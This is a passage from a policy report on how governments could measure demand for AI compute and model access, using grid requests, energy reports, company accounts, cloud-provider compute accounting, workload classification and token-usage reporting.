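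Political intervention has since distorted the figures further. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped giving those of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. ERCOT later resumed sorting projects, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that it had lifted the pause on connections. While the pause lasts, the number of newly connected sites is almost useless as a measure of demand, just as deliveries are a poor measure when a cloud provider has no spare capacity.

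### What the Texas audit collected

Abbott blamed the audit on data centres that had failed to answer an earlier state survey of their power and water use, and he threatened to deny a grid connection to any that did not answer the new one. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reports that the new survey went to 247 projects of at least 75 megawatts and 214 of between 25 and 75 megawatts, with more than 250 questions on topics including power, cooling, finances and ownership.

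By early December, 95% of the projects had responded. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked developers to let it publish their energy and water use, noise levels and location. Only six agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought exact coordinates were part of the problem and offered to publish only the county. This suggests that companies will give a regulator sensitive figures when their grid connection depends on it, but very few will agree to make them public.

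The audit still has large gaps for anyone studying AI. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* says that it covers sites that have not yet switched on, and that ERCOT groups data centres with cryptocurrency mines as "large computational loads". The audit may also miss sites that generate all their own power and sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid.

Answers about ownership may not identify who wants the compute either. Galaxy will hold the electricity contracts for its projects and include the cost of power in its clients' leases. The grid's records would therefore list Galaxy, even if a frontier developer used every chip in the building.

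### Reports of energy actually used

Energy reports avoid the problem of speculative requests because they cover sites that are already running. The European Union has gone furthest in requiring them. Its Energy Efficiency Directive makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy and water use, among other things, every year. Reports for each calendar year are due by 15 May of the next, and January's figures are more than fifteen months old by then. The Commission publishes only aggregate figures. It is also preparing a rating scheme and minimum standards, according to TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, an interview with the business professor Subodha Kumar.

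One reported measure is power usage effectiveness, the power a whole site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. If a site draws 120 megawatts and has a ratio of 1.2, 100 megawatts reaches the machines. Dividing by the ratio removes cooling from the estimate but does not show what the machines were doing, because a bank's payment system and a chatbot can use the same amount of power.

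Energy can also understate growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts and the B200 at about 1,000. Using the total processing performance (TPP) figures given earlier:

H100: 15,800 ÷ 700 ≈ 23 TPP per watt

B200: 36,000 ÷ 1,000 = 36 TPP per watt

A data centre that replaced its H100s with B200s could gain about 60% more computing capacity without drawing more power for its chips, so an energy regulator would not see the increase.

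The United States has no equally broad reporting duty. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, regularly surveys utilities about their sales to residential, commercial and industrial customers, but most data centres are counted as commercial, along with shops and offices. In early 2024 the EIA tried to survey cryptocurrency mines directly under an emergency procedure. The industry sued, and the agency agreed to discard what it had collected and start again with a public consultation.

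The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would create a reporting duty specifically for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) reports that the bill covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, above 50 megawatts that houses equipment for training or running AI. Operators would report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish the reports, except for confidential commercial information. The agency could fine operators more than six months late, but the bill sets no amount.

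Counting connected facilities together would make it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up a campus. The agency would also receive figures specifically from AI sites, which neither the Texas queue nor the EU's reports single out. However, many sites run AI alongside ordinary cloud services, and the bill's questions are about environmental effects, so a regulator would still have to guess how much of the power went to AI. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

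### Customers and contracts in company accounts

US accounting standards require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must report the amount and the part of the business involved, but the standards don't require it to name the customer. In 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, dropped a more explicit requirement to name such customers. Companies must still describe their dependence on a customer if it is important enough to investors.

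In its filing for the quarter to July 2025, NVIDIA reported that one direct customer had provided 23% of its revenue and another 16%, but identified them only as Customer A and Customer B. Direct customers include the server builders and distributors described earlier, so either could have been buying for several cloud companies. A cloud company could also account for 24% of NVIDIA's sales without appearing in the disclosure, if it bought 8% through each of three server builders.

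The 10% threshold also rises in dollar terms as the seller grows. NVIDIA's revenue was about $46.7 billion in that quarter and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so the threshold rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. A customer that bought $6 billion of chips in each quarter would have gone from 13% of revenue to 5%, and would no longer have appeared in the accounts.

Some companies do name their customers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in its 2025 prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. But adding up company accounts can count the same demand twice. If Microsoft resells capacity it rents from CoreWeave, both companies record revenue from the same accelerator-hours.

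Accounts also report contracted future revenue, known as remaining performance obligations. Companies must say roughly when they expect to earn this revenue, which makes it one of the few forward-looking public figures.

The Microsoft figures quoted earlier reveal more than they seem to. The backlog was $678 billion in June 2026, up 84% in a year, or 25% without OpenAI. The backlog a year earlier was therefore:

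$678 billion ÷ 1.84 ≈ $368 billion

If none of the earlier backlog belonged to OpenAI, the other customers' contracts grew by 25% to about $461 billion. That leaves roughly $217 billion for OpenAI, nearly a third of the total. If OpenAI already had contracts in the earlier backlog, its current share must be larger. Readers can therefore calculate a minimum for one customer's commitments from two growth rates and a total, without Microsoft stating those commitments. Anyone who publishes statistics on a market with so few large customers will face the same risk of revealing individual customers' commitments.

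The backlog is much less useful for spotting a sudden rise in use. Companies may leave out contracts that last a year or less, and customers who pay as they go have usually committed to nothing. If thousands of businesses doubled their use of AI models next month on pay-as-you-go terms, Microsoft's backlog might not change. Yet it could jump by $100 billion on the day one developer signed a ten-year contract, long before that developer used any of the chips. (Developers' announced revenue run rates respond faster, and come up later as a sign of acceleration.)

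### Rental prices and delivery times

Rental prices are much quicker to check than accounts. Many cloud companies advertise a price per accelerator-hour, and a regulator could record these prices daily. If customers want more chips than are available, prices should rise.

Prices can also rise because supply fell. Consider a rental market that starts with customers paying $2.00 an hour:

| Situation | Price per accelerator-hour | Accelerator-hours rented |
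|---|---|---|
| Start | $2.00 | 100,000 |
| More customers arrive | $2.60 | 110,000 |
| A provider withdraws some chips | $2.60 | 85,000 |

The price is the same in both later cases, so a regulator needs the quantity of compute rented to tell them apart. But that quantity may not change if new customers arrive just as a provider withdraws chips. The provider may also have withdrawn the chips to train its own models, in which case less compute is rented but total use has not fallen.

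A falling price is just as ambiguous. Amazon cut the price of some of its rented NVIDIA chips by up to 45% in June 2025. A few months later, Microsoft told investors it could not keep up with demand. In January 2026, Amazon raised the price of H200s reserved in advance by about 15%, citing expected supply and demand. A regulator could not have worked out from either price change alone how much more compute customers wanted. Advertised prices may also be a poor guide to demand at the frontier, because the largest developers negotiate long contracts and rarely publish the rates.

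Delivery times also depend on supply as well as demand. The wait for a new chip is roughly the number of unfilled orders divided by monthly output. With 300,000 chips on order and 50,000 made each month, a new customer waits about six months. If a memory shortage cuts output to 30,000, the wait rises to ten months even if nobody orders more. The wait can also shrink during a boom. UBS analysts estimated in early 2024 that the wait for H100s had fallen from between eight and eleven months to three or four. NVIDIA's data-centre sales were still climbing steeply at the time.

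A regulator should read these sources together. Simultaneous rises in prices, waiting times and sales are good evidence of rising demand, while rising prices with falling sales suggest a supply problem.

| Source | What it measures | Delay | Main error | Separates AI from other computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas grid requests | Power that developers ask for, often years ahead | Weeks, or longer when requests arrive in bulk | Duplicate and speculative projects | No, includes cryptocurrency mines |
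| Power used by connected sites in Texas | Electricity drawn by large sites | About a month | Misses self-powered sites and gains in chip efficiency | No |
| EU data-centre reports | Energy and water used in a year | About 4 to 16 months | Shows energy, not computing work | No |
| Proposed US reports from sites above 50 megawatts | Environmental impacts of AI sites | Up to a year or more | Sites that mix AI with other work | Partly |
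| Customers above 10% of revenue | Sales to the largest direct customers | Usually 1 to 4 months | Buyers may be unnamed intermediaries | Only if the seller mostly sells AI chips |
| Contracted future revenue | Signed contracts not yet fulfilled | Usually 1 to 2 months | One huge contract can swamp the total, and pay-as-you-go use is missing | Rarely |
| Chip rental prices | How scarce rentable chips are | Days | Changes in supply | Mostly |
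| Chip delivery times | Unfilled orders relative to output | Weeks | Changes in output | Mostly |

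## How could cloud providers report their customers' compute use, and how could the reports be checked?

Cloud companies bill for AI chips by the hour, so they can measure demand for compute far more directly than a regulator could by studying electricity requests or chip prices. Researchers have made three main proposals for turning these bills into reports to government. The earliest mostly aimed to identify the biggest customers, while the most recent sets out a regular report on how much compute each one used.

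### From customer checks to regular audits

In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that US compute providers run bank-style know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone using more than a set amount of compute. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, partly because better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute.

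Each provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to identify the company's directors and ultimate owners, ask what the compute was for and look into anyone the customer was subletting to. A customer that reached the threshold without passing these checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and customers usually negotiate them with a sales team. They also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

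Providers would report to the government only those customers above the compute threshold that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies on a US sanctions list, companies with unexplained funding, or companies asking for far more compute than developers typically use for cutting-edge models. The last criterion could catch a single developer that suddenly increased its use. But if every large developer doubled its use in the same year, none would stand out, and the government might receive no reports even though total demand had doubled.

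One proposed duty relevant to unmet demand would require providers to record the above-threshold compute they denied to customers as well as the compute they supplied. Egan and Heim mention these records as an aid to investigations, but a regulator could extend them to customers whom a provider turned away because it had no free chips. Neither of the later proposals includes a similar duty.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues worked out the measurement in more detail, calling it "compute accounting" and describing two versions. A theoretical estimate starts from the chips a customer rented and the length of the rental. An empirical estimate uses readings from the machines, such as how busy the chips were or how much data they moved. The theoretical version is cruder, but customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing data it uses. They could distort some machine readings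 by changing how their software runs, though this would probably make it slower.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) turns this into a reporting routine called a "compute provisioning audit". The provider collects each customer's allocation logs and bills, calculates the customer's total FLOP, and checks that total against the accelerator-hours billed. Twice a year it sends the figures, with supporting records, to an accredited auditor or to BIS, the US export-control agency.

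Avellar and Grunewald designed the audits for export control. For example, the US government might let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it limited its compute sales to non-US customers, and the government would then need to check that it had. The November 2026 rule on remote access, which came out after their paper, makes such checks more useful but doesn't require these audits. Because the audits are fairly intrusive, they suggest auditing only heavy users in high-risk countries. A regulator that wanted to measure demand would have to drop that restriction, since it would exclude most of the market.

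It would also need the figures sooner. A surge that began in January might not appear in a twice-yearly report until after June. If providers passed Egan and Heim's 50% and 80% warnings on to the government, those would arrive much earlier, so the two proposals could complement each other.

### Turning chip-hours into FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald use essentially the same formula as in the first section, multiplying a chip's peak speed by utilisation, active time and the number of chips.

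Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days. Each chip has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

- All the chips together: 10,000 × 989 trillion = 9.89 × 10^18 operations per second
- Thirty days: 30 × 24 × 3,600 = 2,592,000 seconds
- The most they could do: 9.89 × 10^18 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP
- At 40% utilisation: 2.56 × 10^25 × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

A cloud provider's bill shows how many accelerator-hours a customer bought, but the compute used also depends on utilisation. For example, 7.2 million hours on accelerators with a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second come to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the bill covers the same number of hours, but the total is 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. The customer crosses it only if utilisation is above about 39%.

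This matters because providers often won't know the true utilisation rate. Avellar and Grunewald would let them use a default where they can't measure utilisation directly, so whoever sets the default could decide which customers cross the threshold. The default would also affect the timing of early warnings. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the provider would issue the 50% warning on day 15 and the 80% warning on day 24. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, it would issue the first warning on day 20, and the rental would end before the second was due.

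The peak speed also depends on the number format, which the 2023 order didn't specify. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists NVIDIA's figures for the A100, an older chip. They range from 19.5 trillion operations per second for one 32-bit format to 624 trillion for 8-bit whole numbers, 32 times as many. A provider that doesn't inspect a customer's work may not know which format the customer is using, so a reporting rule would have to specify one.

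Even an accurate total may not show how much compute went into any one model. The 7.2 million hours might include failed experiments, several smaller models or a month of answering users' questions. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute can be two to four times what it uses for the final training run. On that basis, a customer that used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP might have put only 2.6 × 10^24 to 5.1 × 10^24 into its final model.

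A regulator interested in demand could avoid most of these problems by collecting accelerator-hours by chip model and calculating FLOP itself. If providers did the calculation and one of them raised its default utilisation figure from 30% to 40%, its reported compute would rise by a third without any extra demand. Hours are arguably also the better measure of scarcity, because a customer who runs 10,000 chips at 20% utilisation keeps as many chips from other buyers as one who runs them efficiently.

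### Telling training from inference

Training and inference can use the same chips for the same number of hours, so a regulator can't tell from a jump in chip-hours whether a new model is coming or people are using existing ones more. Cloud companies promise not to inspect their customers' code or data, so they have to infer the type of work from outward signs.

Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication between machines and little traffic to or from the internet. The number format is a less useful clue that a workload is training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that Inflection AI used an 8-bit format for training, although engineers sometimes assume that training needs more precise arithmetic than inference.

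Heim and colleagues suggest combining these signs with customers' own statements. The provider would list the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model, run known jobs on each and record how the machines behave. Customers renting one of those set-ups would declare what they planned to run. Software would then compare the declaration with the machines' behaviour, and staff would follow up on mismatches or unclear results.

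How well this works depends on the software's accuracy. Heim and colleagues cite a figure of 95%, but it comes from research on AI workloads with ten different model designs, so it doesn't show how well a provider could separate training from inference.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether software could distinguish training from other computing jobs using basic hardware readings. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of NVIDIA chip and recorded nine readings each second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1.1% of training jobs and wrongly labelled 3.1% of other jobs as training. The method has a physical basis. A model needs only a "forward pass" through its calculations to produce an answer. Training adds a "backward pass"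 to work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

Even these small error rates would produce mostly false flags if training jobs were much rarer than in the experiment, where they made up 62% of the total. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs and only 50 are training. The software would correctly flag about 49 of the 50, but it would also flag 304 other jobs. About six in seven flags would be wrong, so they would be a poor basis for reporting anyone to a regulator.

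The same software could still produce useful statistics. If training made up 30% of a provider's chip-hours and errors were spread evenly, the software would estimate training's share at about 32%, and a regulator could correct for the known bias. But the errors may not be spread evenly. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight chips. Mislabelling a single frontier customer with 50,000 chips could badly distort a provider's figures.

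Customers can also try to disguise training. When Rahman and Tajdari tested their software on types of disguise it had not seen, its accuracy averaged 92% but fell to about 43% on the hardest type.

More detailed power measurements can help check these reports. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software sorted jobs into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on a telltale dip in power raised the detection rate for the fourth to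 at least 98%.

The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a customer would have to pay for many more chip-hours to do the same work, and those hours would appear on the bill. The disguise that was hardest to detect used a fine-tuning method that updates only a small part of a model, so it is less useful for building a new frontier model from scratch. But all of these results come from a single chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable classification that protects customers' privacy as an unsolved problem, and it is probably still unsolved at the scale of a frontier cluster.

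### Checking the provider's figures

A provider might misreport by mistake, or deliberately to protect an important customer or hide its own use. The easiest check is to require it to account for all its computing capacity. A company with 50,000 chips has 36 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. If it reports that customers used 20 million, it must explain whether its chips were idle, under repair or in use by its own staff for the other 16 million. This makes it harder to leave out a customer, because the provider would also have to invent an explanation for the missing hours.

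Regulators can use an electricity meter to test a provider's claim that chips were idle. Chips draw considerably more power when working than when idle, so if a provider claimed that nearly half the chips at a site were idle but the site drew close to its maximum power, the claim would look suspicious. A meter is much less useful for checking utilisation. As Heim and colleagues note, power does not rise in proportion to computing work, so a meter might not distinguish 30% utilisation from 40%.

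The chips' own sensors are not enough on their own to check the reports. According to the references in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on two old generations of chip, but no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the A100's processor. Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Gargiulo and Kulp have since made some progress on measuring this for one chip, but not for a whole data centre.

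The reported figures are only meaningful if the regulator knows how many chips the provider has. Inspectors can compare a sample of serial numbers with the provider's inventory, but they also need an independent record of which chips the provider should have. BIS holds export records, which show how many chips companies shipped over time but not where those chips are now. One of its programmes for approved data centres already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports, and could serve as a model.

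Someone can also fake an inventory. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and hid from inspectors that machines were missing. The alleged method, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, was to use non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines work and look for tampered labels. They also suggest requiring owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours, perhaps to a nearby US embassy.

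Inspections can also miss entire sites, because inspectors normally visit the ones they know about. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on known facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect a secret weapons programme. A cloud provider could likewise present perfect records for four data centres and leave out a fifth. Electricity records and chip sellers' delivery records could help a regulator find it.

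Avellar and Grunewald would have private auditors do much of the checking, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. BIS would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. They acknowledge that even with auditors, most of these checks begin with documents from the company being examined.

Penalties would also affect whether cloud providers comply. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

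### Customers who use several providers

A customer can divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Banks have long faced the same problem. When US law required them to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as "structuring".

But a customer may use several providers without trying to hide anything, so a regulator can't treat divided work as evidence of wrongdoing. Copenhagen Economics' *Study on compute for GenAI* (2025) found that buyers often use more than one cloud company or combine rented chips with their own. The regulator therefore needs to add up the compute from every source to get even an honest customer's total right.

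Egan and Heim, like Avellar and Grunewald, say that providers should share information, as banks do to spot fraud that no single bank could see. Providers could use a common identifier for each customer and compare how much compute the customer used at each provider. The identifier would also help them avoid double-counting unmet demand when more than one provider turned away the same customer for the same dates.

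Sharing would work only if each customer had the same identity at every provider, so it depends on the ownership checks in Egan and Heim's scheme. Many providers would also have to join. Copenhagen Economics counted more than 100 suppliers of compute for generative AI, so if only the largest cloud companies took part, customers could still rent chips unnoticed from many others.

The companies are also rivals, and US antitrust law may restrict what they can tell one another. Egan and Heim want the antitrust agencies to publish guidance, and they see some hope in those agencies' view that companies may properly share information about cybersecurity threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. (Related methods for adding up several providers' totals come later.)

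### Companies that own their data centres

Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to companies that train models on their own chips, but Egan and Heim left the question partly open. They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their internal compute use, and that the government would probably need new legal authority to require it. Avellar and Grunewald's audits cover compute that cloud companies supply to customers, so the audits would need to be adapted to cover internal use.

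Regulators can't tell how much compute a developer uses from ownership records alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates compute at five leading developers, stresses that the compute a developer uses is not the same as the compute it owns. Some developers mostly rent. A company with its own data centres may also rent chips to others, so a regulator that attributed every chip to its owner would count the customers' use as the company's.

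A cloud provider that uses its own chips could report from the logs it keeps to allocate them among its teams, with separate totals for training, inference and outside customers. Its internal use would be difficult to check because only the provider has records of it. When one company rents chips from another, an auditor can compare both companies' records of the transaction and the payment.

The company also controls the software that reads its chips' sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator could invent readings or replay old ones from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari's method would work here only if the chips were protected against this kind of tampering. Ansari reports estimates that building secure meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into wide enough use would take another four years. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that track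 its operations, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware interfaces.

A probe on the power cable doesn't rely on the operator's software, but the regulator would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores using a chip's timing and memory behaviour to estimate how busy it is, even when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. This method gives statistical signs of activity rather than a count of operations.

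For now, a regulator could probably establish how many chips such a company has from sellers' records and inspections, and judge from the power supply roughly whether they are busy. A company with 100,000 chips could use at most 72 million accelerator-hours in 30 days. But the regulator would largely have to rely on the company's own account of how it divided those hours between training and inference.

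### Reporting names or totals by size

Providers could send regulators a list of large customers and what each one used, or they could group customers by size and report only each group's total. Here is an invented example of the second kind of report, for one provider in one quarter:

| Customer's accelerator-hours | Number of customers | Total accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 900 | 9 million |
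| 100,000 to 1 million | 50 | 15 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 6 | 24 million |
| Over 10 million | 1 | 32 million |

A list of customers that used more than 10 million hours would include only one customer, which accounts for 40% of the provider's business. The regulator could follow that customer's use from quarter to quarter and add its use at other providers, but it would know nothing about the other 60% of the business.

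That missing share is large in the real market too. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half, so reports on those five developers alone would have missed most of the demand for AI compute. Their share may well have grown since.

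GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* argues for also monitoring use below the reporting threshold, both to see trends and to catch customers who split up their work. Totals by size would show trends but would not reveal split work. If a customer used 6 million hours at each of two providers, each provider would put it in the "1 million to 10 million" group. Without names, a regulator could not tell that the customer had used 12 million hours and belonged in the top group.

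Grouping can also create false surges. Suppose one of the six customers in the third row grows from 9.9 million hours to 10.1 million and moves into the top group. That group's total would rise 32%, from 32 million hours to 42.1 million, even though the provider's total grew by only 200,000. Providers could avoid this by grouping customers by their use in the previous quarter.

Cloud providers could also group the figures by type of chip. The OECD's *AI compute* dataset sorts the chips that cloud companies offer into tiers by what they can do. NVIDIA's A100 is in the top tier, for chips that can train models, while its T4 is in a tier for chips suited only to inference. Reporting hours by tier would keep regulators from mistaking a surge in the use of cheap inference chips for growth in frontier training.

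Providers could combine the two kinds of report by naming customers above a threshold and giving totals for everyone else. This would keep thousands of small customers anonymous while letting a regulator trace the few whose use could change the market. Companies would still object to being named, and removing their names might not hide their identities, since the top group in the example above has only one member.

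## How could demand for access to frontier models be reported?

Records of rented chips show little about how much customers use the models running on them, so a regulator would have to ask the developer or a reseller. Either could report how many tokens customers used, how many accounts were active and how many requests it turned away for lack of capacity. For models it offers only to approved organisations, it could also report who applied and who was approved.

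### What developers and resellers already record

Most of these figures exist because companies need them for billing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of four vendors as of May 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. The last two are cloud platforms that also sell other developers' models. All four count the tokens in every request. Anthropic records five figures: tokens the model read, tokens it wrote, tokens stored for reuse, tokens reused, and reasoning or "thinking" tokens, which the model writes while working through a problem before it answers. The count of tokens written already includes reasoning tokens, so a regulator who added the two figures would count reasoning tokens twice.

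Ansari rates twenty possible tools for governing the use of AI models by how ready they are. Token accounting, separate counts for reasoning and stored tokens, account identification and usage limits are in the top category, "currently deployable", which means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Measuring the energy behind each request is in the bottom category, "speculative", because none of the four vendors offers it. The ratings involve some judgement. A second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

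A billing record is not yet evidence that a regulator could rely on, because the company that runs the model controls the software that counts the tokens. Ansari also rated each tool against different kinds of cheating, and never rated token accounting "adequate" against a dishonest company that runs the model, even one with few resources.

Auditors could partly check a developer's report by asking a sample of paying customers for their usage totals, since these customers receive a usage record with each response. This works less well for reasoning tokens, because OpenAI shows customers only a summary of the reasoning and they can't count the tokens themselves. It doesn't work at all for people who use a free app. The requests behind a total may also have been deleted, since OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing.

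A stronger check would use trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can prove cryptographically which program ran inside them. An outsider could then confirm which model produced an answer. Ansari thinks this is two to three years away because the hardware is on sale, but none of the four vendors offers the feature to customers of its models. Even then, proving which model produced one answer would not show that the company had reported every answer.

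Account totals can be misleading because one company can hold several accounts, and one account can serve thousands of employees. Providers identify their account holders, but Ansari distinguishes this from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The recorded location is usually the region that admitted and routed the request, which may be neither the customer's country nor where the chips are.

### Counting refusals

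All four vendors send an error message when a customer exceeds a usage limit. The number of these errors would be easy to report, but it would often misstate unmet demand. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute when Ansari checked, and its fourth tier allowed 4,000. A customer on the lowest tier who sends 60 requests in a minute can get ten errors even if Anthropic has plenty of idle chips.

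Software also tends to retry after an error, so one request may produce several refusals. Customers who know their limit may set their software to stay under it, in which case their unmet demand produces no errors.

A useful report would give the reason for each refusal and count repeated attempts once. It would include applications for higher limits or reserved capacity that the provider rejected because it had no spare chips. It would also cover delays. OpenAI, for example, sells slower "flex" and "batch" processing alongside a priority service. A lengthening batch queue could be an early sign of a shortage, although many customers in it chose slower service for a lower price.

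### Why token counts should not simply be added

Even accurate token counts can mislead a regulator who adds them across models. Models divide text differently, so the same page might be 1,000 tokens for one and 1,200 for another. Some models also use far more tokens to do the same job. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. If customers moved work like this from Gemini to DeepSeek, their token use could double even if they got no more done.

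The amount of computing per token varies even more. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and by a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for every parameter it uses. A developer might charge $0.50 per million tokens for a small model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token, and $5 for a large one that uses 200 billion.

| | January | February | Change |
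|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, tokens | 900 billion | 600 billion | −33% |
| Large model, tokens | 100 billion | 300 billion | +200% |
| All tokens | 1,000 billion | 900 billion | −10% |
| Value at list prices | $950,000 | $1,800,000 | +89% |
| Compute | 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.32 × 10^23 FLOP | +128% |

Customers moved from the small model to the large one. Measured by the raw count, demand fell by a tenth, but the developer needed more than twice as much computing to serve it.

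Converting tokens by price is the easier of the two corrections, because developers publish their prices. But the result changes whenever the prices do. If the developer halved the large model's price in March and customers used as many tokens of each model as in February, the total would fall from $1.8 million to $1.05 million. Statisticians handle the same problem in economic output figures by applying one period's prices to every period. A regulator could do the same, though it would need a rule for new models, which had no price in the chosen period, and for people who pay a flat subscription or nothing.

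Converting by compute requires parameter counts, which developers usually keep secret. A regulator could instead ask how many accelerator-hours the developer used to serve each model. That figure falls when better software lets each chip serve more tokens, even if customers' usage stays the same. The compute measure would suit someone planning electricity supply, but not someone studying how much people use AI. Price is better for studying usage and for judging each developer's market share.

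The compute needed to process a token also varies within a single model. Suppose a lawyer asks ten questions about a 100,000-token contract, and the software sends the whole contract with each question, for a total of a million input tokens. If the developer caches the results of processing the contract the first time, it has to process only about 100,000 of those tokens in full. OpenAI's standard cache expires after five to ten minutes without use, and after an hour at most. If the lawyer spread the same questions over a day, OpenAI might process the whole contract ten times, even though the lawyer's demand hadn't changed.

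Reasoning also makes token counts ambiguous. Google lets customers set how much a model reasons, from minimal to high, and a customer who turns the setting up can use many more tokens without sending more requests. Regulators therefore also need the number of requests. The safest report would give, for each model, the number of requests, the number of tokens of each kind, the list prices and the accelerator-hours used. The regulator could then convert every company's figures in the same way.

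### When a cloud company resells the model

If one company sells another's model, both may hold records of the same tokens. According to Ansari, Bedrock passes on the developer's token counts and keeps its own billing records. For certain powerful models on Vertex AI, including Anthropic's, Google keeps its own logs of requests and responses for 60 days, regardless of the developer's data retention policy.

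Take a developer whose model handles 600 billion tokens for direct customers and 400 billion through a reseller. The reseller also sells 500 billion tokens' worth of other companies' models, which are available nowhere else. If both companies report everything they can see:

developer 1,000 billion + reseller 900 billion = 1,900 billion tokens

Suppose a developer reports selling 1,000 billion tokens, including 400 billion through a reseller, and the reseller reports selling 900 billion, including the same 400 billion. The two reports add up to 1,900 billion, but the true total is 1,500 billion because both include the resold tokens. The regulator could avoid this double counting by asking developers to separate direct sales from sales through each reseller, and resellers to separate their totals by developer. It would then add the developer's 600 billion in direct sales to the reseller's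 900 billion. The regulator could also compare the two companies' figures for the resold tokens, which should match. If the developer reported 400 billion and the reseller 300 billion, the regulator would know to ask why.

The check fails if the developer receives only a share of the revenue and never sees the token counts. In that case, the reseller has to report. A rule would also need to cover companies further down the chain, such as a software firm that buys tokens and sells a coding assistant by the seat. If that firm reported the tokens its assistant used, they would be counted a third time. The rule would prevent this if it counted tokens only where a customer's request reaches the company selling model access, and excluded resale by everyone further down.

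Double counting of customers is harder to fix. A bank with accounts at Anthropic, Bedrock and Vertex AI appears as three customers, and the regulator can't tell that they are the same bank by subtracting one company's total from another's. It would need a common identifier, as it would for compute customers.

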